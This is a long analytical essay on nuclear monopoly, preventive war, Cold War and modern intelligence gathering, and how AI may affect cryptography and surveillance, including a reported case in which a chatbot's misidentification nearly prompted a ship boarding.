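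Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal to the United Nations, thought a warning was not enough. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and manage every plant able to make dangerous quantities of bomb material. It would license and inspect all other atomic work, and it would have free access to every country and the sole right to research atomic explosives. States that built a bomb, seized a plant or obstructed the Authority would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect an offender.

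The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its manufacturing knowledge only once this system was working. American negotiators never fixed a date or spelled out the conditions. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) quotes Truman's instruction to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, adds that they would have six months to pass laws punishing violations. Meanwhile, committees would study how to supervise the ban, and the veto would remain. In August Gromyko dismissed the American emphasis on inspection as "greatly exaggerated", according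 to another press report, *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet side admitted that a second agreement, on supervision, was not guaranteed once the first had taken effect.

Each government had good reason to distrust the other's plan. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory, declare its uranium and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs. If the plan then collapsed, only American engineers would know how to build more. The Soviet Union could also expect to be outnumbered in any body the United Nations set up. Foreign inspectors would also have learned where Soviet industry was and how to damage it, information that American bomber crews lacked. The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe was therefore unusually severe.

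The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its main weapon within three months in return for a promise. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army was still the strongest in Europe. Stalin's state was so closed that it could have built bombs in secret, and it could have vetoed any penalty if it had been caught.

Soviet negotiators later made some concessions. In November 1946 Stalin approved his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Soviet Union also came to accept periodic visits to declared plants, but it offered almost nothing that would reveal hidden ones. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Talks continued until November 1949,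 although the official history published by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

Wu blames the failure partly on American diplomacy. Officials designed a technically sound system but paid little attention to what the Soviet Union could accept, and the United States tested bombs at Bikini less than a month after Baruch's speech. Soviet evidence makes it doubtful that more tact would have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and did not expect Truman to give up the American one. A retired diplomat's recollection is weak evidence on its own, but the date of Stalin's order supports it.

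### The logic of preventive attack

Without an agreement, the United States could keep its monopoly only by stopping the Soviet programme through force or threats. The theory of preventive attack explains why a state in this position might choose war even if it does not want to conquer anyone.

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that they may fail when one state is growing stronger, because nobody will later be able to hold it to a promise not to exploit its new strength, even if the promise is sincere. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism when whoever strikes first has an advantage, and when states bargain over something that would itself make one of them stronger, such as the border defences that Germany gained from Czechoslovakia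 in 1938.

Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute something worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war keeps all of it for good. Let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning now and *q* its chance of winning later. The declining state loses *c* by fighting, and its rival loses *r*. The declining state gives the future a weight *d* between 0 and 1.

War now is worth *p* − *c* to the declining state. In peace, the most it can hope for today is everything, which contributes 1 − *d*. Later, the rival could expect 1 − *q* − *r* from a war and will not settle for less, so the declining state can keep at most *q* + *r*. It therefore fights if

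*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*q* + *r*).

If *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.1, the right side, the value of the best possible peace, is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the damage from war to the declining state is 0.1, fighting is worth 0.8 and it attacks, even if the rival offers to concede everything today. If the damage is 0.5, fighting is worth only 0.4 and it keeps the peace. The two options are equal when the damage is 0.35. The prospect of heavy retaliation can therefore remove the incentive to attack, even for a state that is almost certain to win.

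In the 1940s the Soviet Union could not mount a serious attack on American cities. Those who favoured war or an ultimatum believed, in effect, that *p* was high, *c* was low and *q* was about to fall.

### Who wanted to use the monopoly

Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) sets out the strongest argument for preventive war. A war in the 1940s, when only one side had a few crude bombs, would be terrible, but a later war with hydrogen bombs on both sides would be far worse. The philosopher Bertrand Russell reasoned this way. He wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and he was prepared to carry out the threat. His aim was a world government that could prevent a general nuclear war.

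*A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, reports that Quester's list of advocates also includes Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard, and several generals, among them LeMay and Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project. They did not all want the same thing. Churchill, like Russell, favoured a threat, which might have secured Soviet concessions without a war.

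Quester believes that few people publicly advocated striking first. Gentile describes the idea as widespread in the American military but finds that leaders were often cryptic about it because it violated a strong national ideal. Both can be right, since people who feared public disapproval would have kept their views to internal papers and private conversation.

### Why the United States did not attack

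The military case for attack was weak. The Joint Chiefs' own committee did not expect atomic bombing to defeat the Soviet Union, so the chance of a quick victory was well below 0.9. Western Europe would probably have fallen, its industry would then have supplied the Soviet war effort, and recovering it would have taken years of fighting. If *p* was 0.7 and *c* was 0.3, war was worth 0.4, less than the 0.55 for peace in the example. These values are guesses, but they show how quickly the argument for attack weakens once victory is slow and destructive.

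If Stalin had rejected an American ultimatum to open his country to inspectors, the United States would have had to start the war it hoped to avoid or back down in public. Stalin probably knew roughly how few bombs the Americans had, and in September 1946 he said publicly that atomic bombs were "meant to frighten those with weak nerves".

American leaders also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Leaders who thought they had four more years had little reason to attack immediately, especially while their own arsenal was growing quickly. They also knew too little about the Soviet programme to be confident of finding and destroying its laboratories and plants.

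Even victory might have brought only a pause, because Soviet scientists would have kept their knowledge and a later government could have started again. The formula does not account for this, since it assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. Blackwell notes that Quester himself regards preventive war as much less than a permanent solution. To make the victory permanent, the United States would have had to occupy or inspect an enormous, devastated country for decades.

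Scholars disagree about how much moral and political objections added to these practical ones. Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not begin a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1987), uses the term "self-deterrence" for the American failure to use the bomb between 1945 and 1958. He gives weight to moral scruples, but also to allies' reactions and to doubts about what the weapon could achieve. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), named for a lead that loses its value if its owner does not use it, puts more stress on the military balance. Trachtenberg shows that officials discussed preventive war much more seriously than later generations assumed, and kept doing so until 1954.

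Trachtenberg shows that leaders of a democracy could contemplate preventive war, which is a problem for Quester's thesis. President Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. But most of this evidence dates from after the monopoly, when the arsenal was much larger, and the government still rejected the idea each time. American leaders also objected more to starting a war than to using the bomb. In September 1948 Truman approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons, and he told his defence secretary that he would order their use if he had to.

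NSC 68, the government's April 1950 strategy review, concluded that an American surprise attack would not force the Soviet leaders to surrender and would leave them able to dominate most of Eurasia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. When Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly called for preventive war that August, Truman disowned the speech. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain American choices about nuclear weapons. For 1945 to 1949, however, the practical objections were enough on their own to rule out an attack, so the period does not show what American leaders would have done if an attack had looked easy.

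### Soviet conduct under the monopoly

The Soviet Union responded mainly by copying the weapon. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that the balance had been broken and ordered them to build a bomb, whatever the strain on a ruined economy. Espionage helped Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head. According to a Wilson Center account, Kurchatov drew up requests for technical information, and only he and a few colleagues could judge the material from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the Nagasaki design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the programme a year or two, which is long relative to a four-year monopoly.

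In the meantime the Soviet Union strengthened its air defences and campaigned abroad against atomic weapons, partly to make them politically harder to use. Stalin and Molotov took a hard line in diplomacy to avoid appearing afraid, but they acted more cautiously. Stalin dropped his demand for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, withdrew his troops from Iran by May 1946, and let his claims on the Turkish Straits lapse. His country was exhausted, and he might have done the same without the American bomb. The monopoly did not stop him from tightening his control over Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia, where the communists took power in February 1948.

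The Berlin blockade was the most serious test. In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France, which were preparing to create a West German state, introduced a new currency in their occupation zones. Stalin feared a revived Germany allied with the West. On 24 June Soviet forces cut the last land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone.

The timing looks odd, since Stalin could have waited a year for his own bomb. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state prefers peace because its position will improve with time. They note that some rising states have still gone to war, and ask why such a state would expect its situation to get worse. Stalin expected his situation in Germany to get worse. He told Western ambassadors that once a West German state existed, there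 would be nothing left to discuss.

Stalin kept the risk of war low during the Berlin blockade. Soviet forces did not seriously interfere with the airlift, and Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed the air routes. The Soviets allowed considerable trade between the western sectors and the surrounding zone, and they made no preparations for a wider war. The United States sent sixty B-29s to Britain in July 1948, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and the Soviet government did not visibly react. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of West Germany.

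American atomic bombs probably contributed to this caution, though no known document shows Stalin weighing them in his decisions about Berlin. He took them seriously in private, remarking after the Soviet test that if it had come a year or a year and a half later, the Americans might have "tested" their bomb on the Soviet Union. The monopoly seems to have discouraged him from fighting the United States, but it did not make him give up anything he considered vital, which dominance would have required.

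The Soviet test on 29 August 1949 shocked the West, where governments had expected it to take several more years (Carnegie Council, 2010). American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The Soviet Union had taken four years to follow the United States, the upper end of Bush and Conant's forecast. The United States still had better means of delivery and at least 170 bombs to the Soviet Union's one or two. Later plans for a disarming strike would build on this lead.

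### A larger arsenal or a longer monopoly

If the Soviet Union had first tested a bomb in mid-1953, as American intelligence expected, the American monopoly would have lasted nearly four years longer. By the end of 1953, the United States had 1,169 bombs, with about seventeen times the explosive power of the 1949 arsenal, and many more bombers to carry them. It could have attacked Soviet armies, airfields and supply lines as well as cities. Victory would have been more likely and American losses lower, so the condition for preventive attack might well have been met. This scenario best supports the view that the monopoly failed only because it was too small and too short. It also fits Trachtenberg's finding that American officials still took preventive war seriously in the early 1950s.

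China's conduct suggests that even a large arsenal would not have secured obedience. In late 1950 it sent its army against American troops advancing through Korea towards its border. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none, although its Soviet ally had a few. In the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1958, when the American arsenal had grown to 1,703 and then 7,345 weapons, China was more careful and avoided direct attacks on American forces. The bombs may have made the difference, but China also lacked a navy that could challenge the American fleet, trusted Soviet support less, and had much less at stake on a few offshore islands than on its own frontier. The Korean case is more relevant to dominance because Chinese leaders believed their security was in danger and fought despite the bomb.

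To keep its monopoly for longer, the United States would also have had to stop more than one rival. Britain, which had helped to build the first bomb, tested its own in 1952, and France and China followed in 1960 and 1964. Stopping allies as well as enemies would have required inspectors in all of their countries, under something like Baruch's Authority, imposed by force on governments that had not agreed to it.

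## American intelligence gathering and rivals' countermeasures

After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States had no inspectors in the Soviet Union and had to watch it from outside. Over the following decades, the United States and its allies came closer to global surveillance than anyone else has. American satellites photographed every country, and American and allied listening posts and cable taps collected communications from most of them. The closest partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, share intercepted communications with the United States in a group called the Five Eyes. But America's main rivals kept many of their most important secrets and eventually began to watch the United States as well.

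### Photographs from above

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed this "Open Skies" proposal as a cover for espionage. He had a point, because the United States would have learned much more than the Soviet Union. Anyone could already buy maps and aerial photographs of the United States, while most of the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners. Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. Khrushchev later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had only a handful that could reach the United States.

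The United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission on 4 July 1956. The U-2, built for the CIA, cruised at about 70,000 feet (21 kilometres), higher than Soviet fighters could climb. The CIA had hoped that Soviet radar would not track it reliably, but radar operators followed it from the start, and Moscow protested within a week. The Soviet government did not publicise the flights because doing so would have revealed that it could not stop them.

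American U-2 spy planes made about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union before a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk on 1 May 1960. The Soviet Union had needed nearly four years to counter the plane, about as long as it had needed to build an atomic bomb. American officials claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, until Khrushchev announced that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. A summit in Paris collapsed, and Eisenhower ended the overflights.

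Less than four months later the United States had a replacement, the Corona satellites. They took photographs on film and dropped it in a capsule, which an aircraft caught as it came down by parachute. After more than a dozen failed launches, the first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, showing only objects about ten metres across or larger, but that was enough to find missile sites. During the 1960 election, John F. Kennedy had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, which meant the gap favoured the United States.

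Film from Corona satellites took days or weeks to reach analysts, and pictures of Soviet troops massing around Czechoslovakia in August 1968 arrived after the invasion. From 1976, newer satellites could transmit images within minutes, but they still could not show what was inside buildings. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how large it was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

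### Why rivals tolerated spy satellites

In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that the United Nations ban the use of satellites for spying, but it dropped the demand in 1963. By then it had spy satellites, and a ban would have stopped it from using them to watch American forces. Its legal case was also weak, because Sputnik had passed over dozens of countries in 1957 without their permission.

Stopping the satellites would also have been difficult. Both superpowers tested anti-satellite weapons, but either could have launched replacements for lost satellites and retaliated against the other's. A government that lost its satellites in a crisis might have taken the loss as the first step of a nuclear attack.

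The two governments wrote this tolerance into the arms control agreements they signed in May 1972. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. Each also promised not to deliberately conceal its forces in ways that would impede verification. The United States did not officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until President Carter mentioned them in a 1978 speech.

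This arrangement eased the security dilemma, because a government that can count its rival's missile silos does not have to plan for the largest number it can imagine. Satellites of the time were much better at counting fixed silos than at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, so surveillance did not take away either side's ability to retaliate. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, satellites revealed enough to check an agreement but not enough to make an attack attractive.

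States outside the arrangement had more reason to hide their activities. In 1995 American satellites spotted India preparing a nuclear test, and the American ambassador used the photographs to press Indian officials to call it off, which also showed them what the satellites could see. Before its tests in May 1998, India did much of the work at night, returned heavy equipment to the same places by morning, and planned around when satellites passed overhead. The CIA gave no warning of the tests.

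The number of satellites has since grown enormously. In 2025 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said it had launched more than 200 in about two years. The US Space Force counted more than 500 Chinese satellites that could support surveillance and reconnaissance. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American one covers one agency's recent launches, while the Chinese one includes satellites that the armed forces can use but may not own. But they do show that the United States is no longer the only country able to watch the world from orbit. China also has an optical satellite, Yaogan-41, in an orbit high enough to watch the western Pacific continuously.

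The United States and China have no treaty that protects their intelligence satellites. The United States and Russia had long promised not to interfere with each other's, but New START, their last nuclear arms treaty and the one that contained this promise, expired in February 2026. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a 2007 missile test, which showed that it could attack American satellites in low orbits. A fleet of hundreds of small satellites is harder to destroy than a few large ones. The United States and China both now depend on their satellites, so each still has reason to leave the other's alone in peacetime, but neither can count on that restraint in a war.

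### Crypto AG

Photographs show what a government has built but rarely what it plans to do. To learn other governments' plans, the United States tried to read their messages, and for half a century it did so partly through a Swiss company that sold them encryption machines. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF, drew on internal histories by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

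In 1951 Boris Hagelin, the inventor who owned Crypto AG, made a handshake deal with his old friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and sell older, weaker models to the rest. In return, the United States would make up his lost sales.

The arrangement became more ambitious when electronics replaced mechanical gears in Crypto's machines. Peter Jenks of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, saw that a circuit could appear to produce an endless random stream while repeating often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. The NSA designed the inner workings of Crypto's first fully electronic machine, the H-460 of 1967. In 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, using a Liechtenstein law firm to hide their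 names. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but the rigging could cut the time needed to decode them from months to seconds.

More than 120 countries bought the machines, and the intelligence agencies made millions of dollars in profit from the sales. At times in the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded had been sent on these machines. The United States could monitor Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis of 1979, and it passed Argentine military secrets to Britain during the Falklands War.

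The Soviet Union and China, the two countries that mattered most for dominance, never bought from Crypto AG. They suspected its Western ties and made their own ciphers, which were nearly impenetrable in the early 1950s. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* describes them as the only countries that never bought its products, which can't be literally right, since the world has about 190 states. The United States still learned about the Soviet Union and China indirectly, by reading what other governments wrote about their dealings with them.

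Customers were slow to react even when they had grounds for suspicion. President Reagan publicly hinted that the United States was reading Libyan messages, and in 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, who did not know that his machines were rigged. Argentina grew suspicious after the Falklands War, but a company representative reassured its officials and it kept buying. The Germans left in the early 1990s because they thought the risk of exposure was too great. The CIA bought their share and continued the operation until 2018. SecurityWeek reports that a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and that it benefited from the information.

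Most of the details come from histories written by the agencies that ran the operation, and they naturally describe it as a triumph. Yet even by their account, it gave the United States a deep view of weaker states and allies but only a partial, second-hand view of its strongest rivals.

### The Snowden documents

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of classified documents about how the agency and its partners collected communications from the internet and telephone networks. Through a programme called PRISM, the NSA obtained data from nine American internet companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It also took data directly from the fibre-optic cables that carry much of the world's traffic. Britain's equivalent agency, GCHQ, tapped cables that landed in Britain. It stored the content of communications for three days and records of who had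 contacted whom for thirty days. In the Bahamas, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the country.

One internal tool counted 97 billion records from computer networks worldwide in March 2013. Most were metadata, such as who had contacted whom and when. The five countries with the most records were Iran, Pakistan, Jordan, Egypt and India, not Russia or China.

In their leaked budget for 2013, American intelligence agencies asked for $52.6 billion, yet listed important gaps in what they knew about China's new fighter aircraft, the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and how Russian leaders would react to upheaval in Moscow. They knew almost nothing about the intentions of the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. Cable taps did not reach the places where he and his closest officials made their plans.

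Human sources might have filled some of these gaps, but rivals hunted them. According to the New York Times, China killed or imprisoned between 18 and 20 CIA informants from 2010 to 2012, destroying a network that had taken years to build.

### How other countries responded

Companies and governments responded to the leaks mainly by encrypting more, buying less American equipment and keeping data at home.

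| Response | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that users loaded over an encrypted connection | Under 40% (2015) | 81% (early 2020) |
| Cisco products on the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list | 60 (2012) | 0 (2014) |
| Countries that required some kinds of data to stay within their borders | 35 (2017) | 62 (2021) |

The first row uses Firefox browser figures published by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates. The leaks were only one cause of the rise, since free certificates also made encryption cheap and browsers began to warn users about sites without it. But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that, by the NSA's estimate, Snowden had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years.

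Encryption between a user and a website protects messages only in transit, so it mainly hinders agencies that tap cables. The company running the website can still read the messages, and an American court can still order it to hand over copies. Records of who contacted whom also remain largely visible. Agencies that could no longer read cable traffic therefore had more reason to rely on companies or break into computers.

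China reacted most strongly against American equipment. Reuters found that by 2014 Cisco, the American network hardware maker, had lost its place on China's central purchasing list, while local suppliers had added thousands of products to it. China probably also wanted to protect its own companies. American officials had similar fears about Chinese equipment and have required small telephone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE hardware, at an estimated cost of nearly $5 billion.

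Russia passed a law in 2014 that requires companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia, and China adopted similar rules in 2017. Storing data domestically gives local police easier access to it, which was one of the attractions for both governments, but it does not protect the data from hackers. The figures in the table's last row are from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes such laws.

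Rivals also spied on the United States. In 2015 the United States discovered that Chinese hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Starting in 2024, officials disclosed that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had entered at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers reached the systems that the United States had required telephone companies to build for court-ordered wiretaps, and they collected calls by senior politicians. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 American victims and others in about 80 countries.

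Encryption software from Juniper Networks, an American company, generated random numbers with a method that the NSA had promoted and, according to the Snowden documents, had probably weakened. In 2012 intruders changed one number in the software so that they could decrypt customers' traffic themselves. Juniper did not notice until 2015. Bloomberg later traced the intrusion to hackers working for China.

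### What AI adds

Intelligence agencies have long collected more than their staff can review. AI reduces this backlog. Software can transcribe and translate intercepted calls, leaving linguists to check the important ones. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which trained software to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, because its drones recorded more than analysts could watch. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, credits AI-assisted intelligence with enabling missions that would have been impossible years ago, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

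The same tools make surveillance cheaper for everyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jing'an, a Chinese firm, said it had followed more than 100 American warships within days by combining public ship and flight data. The firm also claimed to have recorded more than 100,000 military movements. American officials doubt that such firms can intercept the communications of stealth aircraft, but ships and ordinary aircraft are easier to follow. In September, Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed that someone linked to Iran had used its Claude models to build a system for tracking American naval forces from public information.

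AI also finds flaws in software, and a flaw can let an agency read messages on a phone or computer before the owner encrypts them. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems, but they must find and fix many flaws, while an attacker may need only one. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of these companies sell security products, but they also run much of the infrastructure at risk.

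On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, its main American competitor, said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They had told the American government, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

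Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the owner of the matching private key can open it. Its security depends on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. A mathematical shortcut for solving one of these problems would weaken every system that relies on that problem, however well built.

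*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about what the companies found. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the government's advice that there may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve was broken, but he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. An attack can count as a break even if it takes too many resources to carry out.

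The new "post-quantum" encryption standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, already offer a remedy because they rely on different mathematics that the discoveries do not affect. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive American systems to switch to the new standards faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The article links the NSA's advice to separate Anthropic research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that research, and outside cryptographers do not consider the research a threat to encryption in use.

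### How long a secret advantage lasts

Past cases give a rough idea of how long a state can keep an advantage of this kind.

| Secret | How rivals or the public learned of it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| American and British access to Soviet military ciphers after 1945 | William Weisband, a Soviet agent among the American codebreakers, reported it; the Soviet Union changed its ciphers in 1948 | About two years |
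| American tap on a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk | Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, sold the secret | About ten years |
| GCHQ's invention of a form of public-key encryption in 1973 | Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinvented it in 1977 | Four years |
| A method of attacking ciphers that IBM and the NSA knew by 1974 | Two Israeli cryptographers rediscovered and published it in 1990 | About sixteen years |
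| EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017 | More than five years |

These are famous cases, and the list leaves out any undiscovered secrets. Even so, a state can evidently keep an advantage for years if its rivals don't know about it. Once they find out, the state can quickly lose the advantage, or rivals can use it against that state. North Korean hackers were using EternalBlue within a month of its publication, and Russian hackers within three months.

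A weakness found by AI will probably stay exclusive to its finder for less time than the mathematical discoveries of the 1970s did. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and rivals have similar tools. Chinese AI models helped researchers find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Those were experimental designs, which are much easier to break than systems that experts have attacked for decades. China is testing 119 proposals for its own standards, so it need not depend on American ones.

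The American government is trying to slow the spread of this knowledge. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report citing two anonymous sources, describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and to let the NSA see important findings first. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have already paused such research at the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to make these decisions.

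Christopher Soghoian, the security expert who collected the guesses about the algorithms, expects the policy to fail because foreign companies will do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Another Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate also holds for cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. But nobody has published a comparison for cryptography alone, and general tests of AI models may not reliably predict who will find the next weakness.

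The United States also had to choose between exploiting the weaknesses and fixing them. American banks, companies and government offices use the same public standards as everyone else, so officials could not tell them to switch without alerting rivals, who could then switch too. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. If it did, it has now given up part of a secret advantage to protect American systems.

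Switching encryption does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed that information is safe only if *x* + *y* is less than *z*, where *x* is the number of years it must stay secret, *y* is the years needed to change the encryption, and *z* is the years until an enemy can break the old encryption. Suppose the United States could already decrypt recorded messages, so *z* is zero, and a rival finished switching in 2030. If the rival's messages stay sensitive for ten years, the last vulnerable ones would be worth reading until 2040. This is the best case for a lasting advantage, but it assumes that the weaknesses make decryption practical, which neither company has said.

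A rival can also use one-time pads instead of public-key cryptography for its most important messages. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender and receiver share in advance and use only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally likely, so no mathematician or AI system can work out the right one. American codebreakers read some Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s only because a Soviet office had printed duplicate pads. Someone has to deliver the keys, but this has become easier because a one-terabyte drive can hold enough for over 300 million messages of 500 words. To read one of these messages, an American agency would have to steal the key, break into the computer where the message was written or recruit someone who had read it.

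AI could improve the second of these methods considerably, which is the stronger reason to think the old limits may no longer hold. New encryption standards don't protect a command post whose computers run flawed software. If one state's AI systems found flaws much faster than its rivals' systems could repair them, that state might gain access to many networks at once. The rivals could still disconnect their most sensitive computers or use paper, as some already do, but their communication would be slower.

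### Why more data is not knowledge

An intelligence agency may collect the right information and still fail to understand it. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the United States. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in 1962 that the relevant signs had been present but were buried among many others that pointed elsewhere, and became obvious only after the attack.

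AI can sort through such material much faster, but it can also add errors. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an incident from spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the armed forces claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed American personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, before officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

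*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the goods. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary analysis. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a merchant ship need not lead to war, but China would have had good reason to see the boarding as a hostile act.

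Searches for rare dangers are especially prone to such mistakes. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and a system always detects it but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The system will flag about 101 ships, only one of which carries nuclear parts. A second check of the same accuracy, using independent evidence, would leave that ship and about one other. If the second step only rewrites the first result, all 101 ships remain under suspicion, although the report looks more convincing.

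Agencies can also hold correct information that never reaches the people who need it, a problem that more satellites or intercepted calls would not fix. Investigators found that this happened before an American missile hit an Iranian school in February 2026, killing an estimated 120 children. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, by The Decoder, cites a Los Angeles Times report that someone had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that the computer systems involved did not share data.

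Rivals can deliberately make these problems worse. A government that knows that American software reads cargo lists, ship transponders and intercepted messages can plant false entries in all of them. Bradley warned that even simple AI tools let hostile groups undermine commanders' confidence in digital information. Deception is an old countermeasure and much cheaper than hiding a missile factory or shooting down a satellite.

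## Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces

The main military route to dominance is the disarming first strike. A state that could destroy every nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate would remove the threat that protects those rivals from attack. It might not have to strike, because a government that knew its weapons would not survive might give in.

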